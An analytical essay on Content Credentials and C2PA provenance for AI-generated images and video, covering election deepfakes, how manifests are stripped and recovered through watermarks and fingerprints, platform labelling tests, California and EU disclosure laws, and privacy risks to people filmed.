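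It is harder to tell from what Microsoft published how much campaigns used these tools. The April announcement contains no user numbers. When Warner asked about candidates' use of credentials in their public communications, Microsoft answered that it expected to lead hundreds of training sessions on four continents between the signing of the accord and the US presidential election, with nearly 1,000 participants in all. Even 200 sessions would average fewer than five people each. The sessions covered deceptive AI in general, with the signing tools as one item, and the forecast doesn't show how many participants went on to use them.

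Warner also asked what engagement rate Microsoft's public education work had achieved. Microsoft described grants, a children's video series and an awareness campaign in all 27 EU countries, but gave no rate.

### A forged recording of a candidate

Suppose a week before an election, somebody uses an open model that doesn't attach Content Credentials to make a video of a candidate insulting pensioners at a private dinner. The video looks as if a guest filmed it on a phone. Microsoft's checking site would find no credentials in it, but it would usually find none in a genuine phone video either.

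A campaign that uses the tools can respond to a forgery with a signed denial, so that nobody can pass off a false statement as the campaign's response. If the forger worked from a published speech, the campaign can produce the signed original for comparison. If the forgery is supposed to show the candidate on a particular evening, signed footage of the candidate somewhere else that evening would also help.

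The campaign cannot use the missing signature to show that the dinner video is false, because no campaign would sign a video like that even if it were real. A genuine leak is about as likely to lack a signature as a forgery, so the missing signature should not change the voter's opinion.

A forged campaign advertisement is a better case for the tools. Suppose, using rates invented for illustration, that a campaign signs 95% of its advertisements, the manifest survives in 90% of the copies voters see, and the forger has no valid signature. About 86% of genuine copies then have a credential. A voter who thought an advertisement equally likely to be real or forged should raise the probability of forgery from 50% to about 87% on finding no credential. If only 10% of copies keep the manifest, the probability rises to just 52%. The platforms largely control that survival rate, though the campaign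 controls how much it signs.

Signing can also help a dishonest candidate. If a guest really did film the candidate at the dinner, the candidate can truthfully point out that the video has no credentials. The more voters expect credentials, the better this excuse will work.

Finding out whether the dinner video is real would still take investigators or a detector, and Microsoft also supported detection. It told Warner that it was supplying classifiers, staff and data to TrueMedia, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni. TrueMedia gave governments, civil society groups and journalists free tools for checking whether AI had made or manipulated an image or video. Microsoft also opened a portal where candidates could report deepfakes of themselves, but only on its own platforms.

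## Stripping, adoption and privacy: the criticisms and the replies

A manifest is easy to lose because it is a separate block of data in the file. A program can accidentally remove it by rewriting the file without copying that block, and a screenshot never contains it. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, clips from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept their credentials when saved with the download button but lost them when saved by right-clicking and choosing "Save as".

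Adobe and Microsoft both accept that manifests get lost. Their answer is to keep a second copy of the manifest online and use the picture itself to find it.

### How durable credentials recover a manifest

With what Adobe calls durable credentials, a program that signs a picture also hides a watermark in the pixels, computes a fingerprint, and sends a copy of the manifest to an online store. If the manifest later goes missing, a validator can read an identifier in the watermark and use it to fetch the stored copy. If the watermark is unreadable too, the validator can compute the picture's fingerprint again and search the store for a close match.

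In *To Authenticity, and Beyond!* (2024), John Collomosse and Andy Parsons of Adobe treat metadata, watermarks and fingerprints as three pillars of provenance, each meant to make up for a weakness in the others. Signed metadata can hold a long history but is easily removed. A watermark survives most ordinary processing but has room for little more than an identifier, and a skilled attacker may be able to copy it from one picture to another. The validator would then fetch a genuine manifest for the wrong picture, but comparing fingerprints should reveal the mismatch. Nobody can strip a fingerprint, since anyone can recompute it from the picture, but two different pictures can have the same one.

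Young and colleagues at Microsoft also want to link manifests to watermarks, but they give fingerprints a much smaller role. They conclude that fingerprinting cannot produce high-confidence results and is expensive at scale, and would keep it for investigators who can compare the pictures by eye. They also advise public validators to show only high-confidence results, or at least separate them clearly from the rest. Adobe is less cautious about this, as its searchable cloud store shows.

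### Microsoft's 60 combinations

To find out when recovery can be trusted, Young and colleagues considered an image that Microsoft had generated and signed in its own cloud, with all three methods in use. They listed 60 combinations of results that a validator might get from the manifest, the watermark and the fingerprint, allowing for attacks and for databases that fail to respond. They rated 20 of them as high confidence. Sorting their list by what has happened to the manifest in the file gives this:

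| Manifest in the file | Combinations | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Present, and its hash matches | 16 | 16 |
| Present, but its hash does not match | 22 | 2 |
| Missing | 22 | 2 |

In 16 of the 20, then, the original manifest is still there and passes its checks, so the validator has no need of the watermark. Recovery achieves high confidence in only four of the other 44. In each of those four, the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly. (These are counts of situations, and some are far more common than others, so nobody should read 4 in 44 as a success rate.)

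The low rating for fingerprints is partly puzzling. In some combinations, the validator finds a stored manifest through the fingerprint alone and the hash in that manifest matches the file, yet the rating is still "lowest". An exact match on a cryptographic hash should identify the file however the validator found the manifest. The only explanation in the list is that the result depends on how fine-grained the fingerprints are and that a person should review it. Adobe's third pillar may therefore deserve more credit than Microsoft gives it, at least for files whose bytes have not changed.

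Most files that lose a manifest on social media do change, however, and two cases show why that matters.

In the first case, somebody runs a signed AI picture through a program that deletes only the manifest. The validator finds no manifest, so it reads the watermark and fetches the stored copy of the manifest. It then computes the picture's hash, which still matches because the hash never covered the manifest's own bytes. The validator has an exact copy of what Microsoft signed, so the stripping has done no lasting damage.

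In the second, the same picture goes to a social network that recompresses it. The watermark survives and leads to the same stored manifest, but the hash doesn't match because recompression has altered the bytes. Young and colleagues rate this as low confidence. Editing a weapon into the picture would give the same result if the watermark survived. A matching fingerprint doesn't show which of the two happened either, because a small edit can change what a picture means without changing its fingerprint.

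Only the first case restores full assurance. The second shows only that the picture resembles one that Microsoft signed. That may be enough for an AI label, since a recompressed synthetic image is still synthetic, but it is not enough to certify a news photograph, which requires ruling out changes such as the added weapon. If validators followed Microsoft's advice, the public would usually see no provenance information for a recompressed picture.

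The platform could avoid the problem by checking the original at upload and signing the smaller version itself, with the original listed as its source. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore this. Readers would then have to trust the platform's account of what it did, but the hash would match the picture they see.

Deliberate removal is harder to counter. Young and colleagues cite researchers who removed watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality. They also warn against making watermark-reading software available to everyone, because an attacker can keep adjusting a picture and testing it until the watermark disappears. Using several watermarks or separate keys would help. Still, making it easier for the public to look up a lost manifest also helps attackers learn how to prevent the lookup. Microsoft would restrict its AI detectors for much the same reason, so durable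 credentials lose part of the advantage that signatures had over detection.

### What happens to credentials on social media

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) define a useful measure, durability, in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review by researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Durability is the chance that a verifier can still recover a signal after a file has travelled its usual route, given that the signal was recoverable at the start. A durability of 0.9 means that a verifier can still recover the signal in 90% of such cases.

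The best-known test of manifests on social media is the Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Reporters made one video with Sora, confirmed that it had credentials naming OpenAI and generative AI, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice, which read "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI and appeared in a description they had to click to open.

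One clip is a small sample, and the platforms had not all made the same promises. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use credentials to label AI video, Meta and Pinterest had promised to label only AI images this way, and Snapchat had no apparent connection with the standard. But Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all sat on C2PA's steering committee at the time, and three of them own platforms of the kind that failed the test. Jenks, C2PA's chair, told The Washington Post that users must have access to information about how content was made and that the industry had to keep "evolving our approaches".

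In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test of platforms' labels. It put up 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or about 33%. Pinterest did best at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only content made with its in-app tool. Parsons replied that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them only internally, and that he expected more of them to display the information in the coming months.

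He was mostly right about the direction. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026, repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved:

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
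| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

The generators are partly to blame. Meta did not seem to be adding credentials to pictures from its meta.ai service, so other platforms had no manifest to read. Labelling could work very well when a generator did add credentials. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), from the news industry standards body IPTC, highlights the finding that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. This is probably the best evidence for the founders' view that the system works when everyone takes part.

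Platforms can also label an image without reading its credentials. In screenshots that Young and colleagues took of one signed image from Microsoft Designer, LinkedIn displayed the credential automatically, but on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube the AI label appeared after the uploader had declared the image AI-made. Labels that rely on uploaders' declarations would work equally well without C2PA, and a deceptive uploader would not make the declaration.

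### Whether membership counts as adoption

The founders usually reply that adoption is growing. C2PA counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates. TikTok joined the steering committee in July 2026, and the UK government ran a trial in October. Young and colleagues list cameras and phones from Google, Nikon, Leica and Canon that have implemented the standard, though Nikon's later trouble with its certificates shows that a product launch can be reversed.

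This is good evidence that companies want a say in the standard and that more files are now signed when they are created, but weak evidence that people see the credentials. TikTok was already a general member when it stripped the credentials from The Washington Post's clip, and Meta was on the steering committee when Instagram labelled one image in seven. Signing cameras may be useful for a newspaper's own archive, but they don't help its readers if the manifest is lost before the image reaches them.

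The gap has an obvious commercial explanation. A generator's maker can add a manifest with little effort and point to it when regulators ask about deepfakes. A platform has to preserve the data through its own processing, design a display and answer complaints from photographers whose pictures get an AI label, and it gains little in return. Indicator quotes Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, saying that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow and only need the will. Legislators in California and the EU have begun to press platforms to act.

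### What the law now requires

California's AI Transparency Act came into operation on 2 August 2026, after a delay from January, and legislators rewrote much of it within two months. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the new version, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September. It covers anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California, whereas the earlier version covered only systems with more than a million monthly users.

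These providers must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio that their systems create or alter, as far as is technically feasible. It must include the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and date, whether the system created or altered the content, and a unique identifier. It must also be compatible with widely recognised industry standards and "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Minor modifications such as cropping, resizing and colour changes don't count. Providers must also offer a free tool that checks for their own disclosures, but they no longer have to offer users a visible label.

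The act does not name C2PA, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes, though a C2PA manifest can hold everything on the list. But a manifest alone can hardly be called extraordinarily difficult to remove when it vanishes with "Save as". The wording pushes providers towards adding watermarks, and Young and colleagues think even the best watermarks fall short of that standard against a sophisticated attacker. Providers will have to rely heavily on the qualification about technical feasibility.

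A 2025 amendment, summarised in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, requires large platforms from 1 January 2027 to detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification. They must tell users when such data reliably shows that AI made or substantially altered something, or that a camera captured it. They must also retain the data where technically feasible and let users inspect it. If platforms comply, this will directly address what The Washington Post found. The April version of a later bill, the California State Assembly's *AB 2713* (2026), barred platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data from files that users download.

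From 2027 the amendment also prohibits sites that host AI models from knowingly offering systems that don't place such disclosures in their output. This is meant to cover open models, which voluntary credentials have never covered. The ban applies only if the host knows the disclosures are missing, and it won't help with copies that people have already downloaded and modified.

Cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale in California on or after 1 January 2028 must give users the option of including a hidden disclosure and, according to the California State Assembly, must embed it by default.

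In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form that makes them detectable as AI-made. It also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, with some exceptions. The duties began on 2 August 2026, but Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* gives 2 December as the date by which all providers in the EU had to make their content detectable. The 82 companies that signed the relevant part of a voluntary code also agreed to build a public detector. Content Credentials on their own can't satisfy Article 50, because plain text has nowhere to store a manifest.

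A legal duty doesn't guarantee a working product. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 large AI providers in August 2026 and found that seven appeared to have no dedicated public tool for checking their output. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

The founders originally argued that honest people would adopt credentials because they had something to prove. That still applies to a newspaper signing its photographs, but not to AI labelling, where a company in California or the EU must mark its output whether or not it benefits. Rising use from 2027 will therefore be poor evidence that the public finds credentials helpful. Compulsory use might also lower their quality. Young and colleagues worry that the rule on "widely adopted specifications" could lead platforms to display ordinary unsigned metadata,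 which anyone can edit, next to signed manifests. Readers who learn that one kind is unreliable may well stop trusting both.

### Privacy and who gets to choose

A record of where a picture came from can also help somebody find the person who took it. WITNESS and the World Privacy Forum, a US research group, have both criticized C2PA on privacy grounds. C2PA replies that nobody has to include their identity and that people can redact details they don't want to share.

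This is an accurate account of the standard. When a later program adds a new manifest, it can redact an assertion by deleting it from an earlier manifest and recording the deletion. It can't delete the list of actions or the hard binding, which the validator needs. A viewer can tell that something is missing without learning what it was.

Suppose a documentary filmmaker interviews a union organiser in hiding, using a phone that signs its footage with the time and place. A careful filmmaker working alone can switch off the location beforehand or redact it before release, so the reply is convincing in this case. But the organiser, who is in the most danger, depends entirely on the filmmaker's care.

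Suppose the filmmaker works for a production company that requires full credentials on everything its crews shoot. The standard still treats the location as optional, but the employer decides whether to include it. Or a broadcaster may buy the film only if it receives the original files unredacted, so that it can defend the footage if someone calls it fake. That is a sensible demand from a news organisation, but it puts the organiser's location in another company's archive, where it remains even if the broadcast version is redacted.

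Default settings matter more than either because most people never change them. Under California's rule for capture devices, new phones and cameras will embed a hidden disclosure by default. The disclosure need not contain anyone's name, but a time and a device model can narrow down who filmed a small meeting, especially for someone with a list of those present.

Durable credentials make redaction less reliable. If the filmmaker's original manifest is in an online store and the released film still contains the watermark that points to it, somebody may be able to recover the location the filmmaker removed. To prevent this, whoever runs the store would also have to delete or restrict the old record. The technology that restores accidentally stripped manifests also restores those that people stripped for their own safety, and a validator can't distinguish the two cases. Young and colleagues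 leave open whether manifest stores should be centralised or distributed and who should have access to them, so for now each operator decides.

Morrison Foerster explains that under California's SB 1000, an AI provider's checking tool generally may not reveal personal information found in a file unless the person concerned has expressly consented. The provider also may not keep more information about the tool's users than compliance strictly requires, or require people to provide more than that to use its AI system. These rules are useful, but they govern only providers and their tools, and don't stop a production company or broadcaster from asking for the full record.

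Young and colleagues accept that the most secure signing services, which run online, will be neither feasible nor desirable in many high-risk situations. But if the public learns to doubt unsigned footage, the filmmaker will have to choose between protecting the organiser and being believed.
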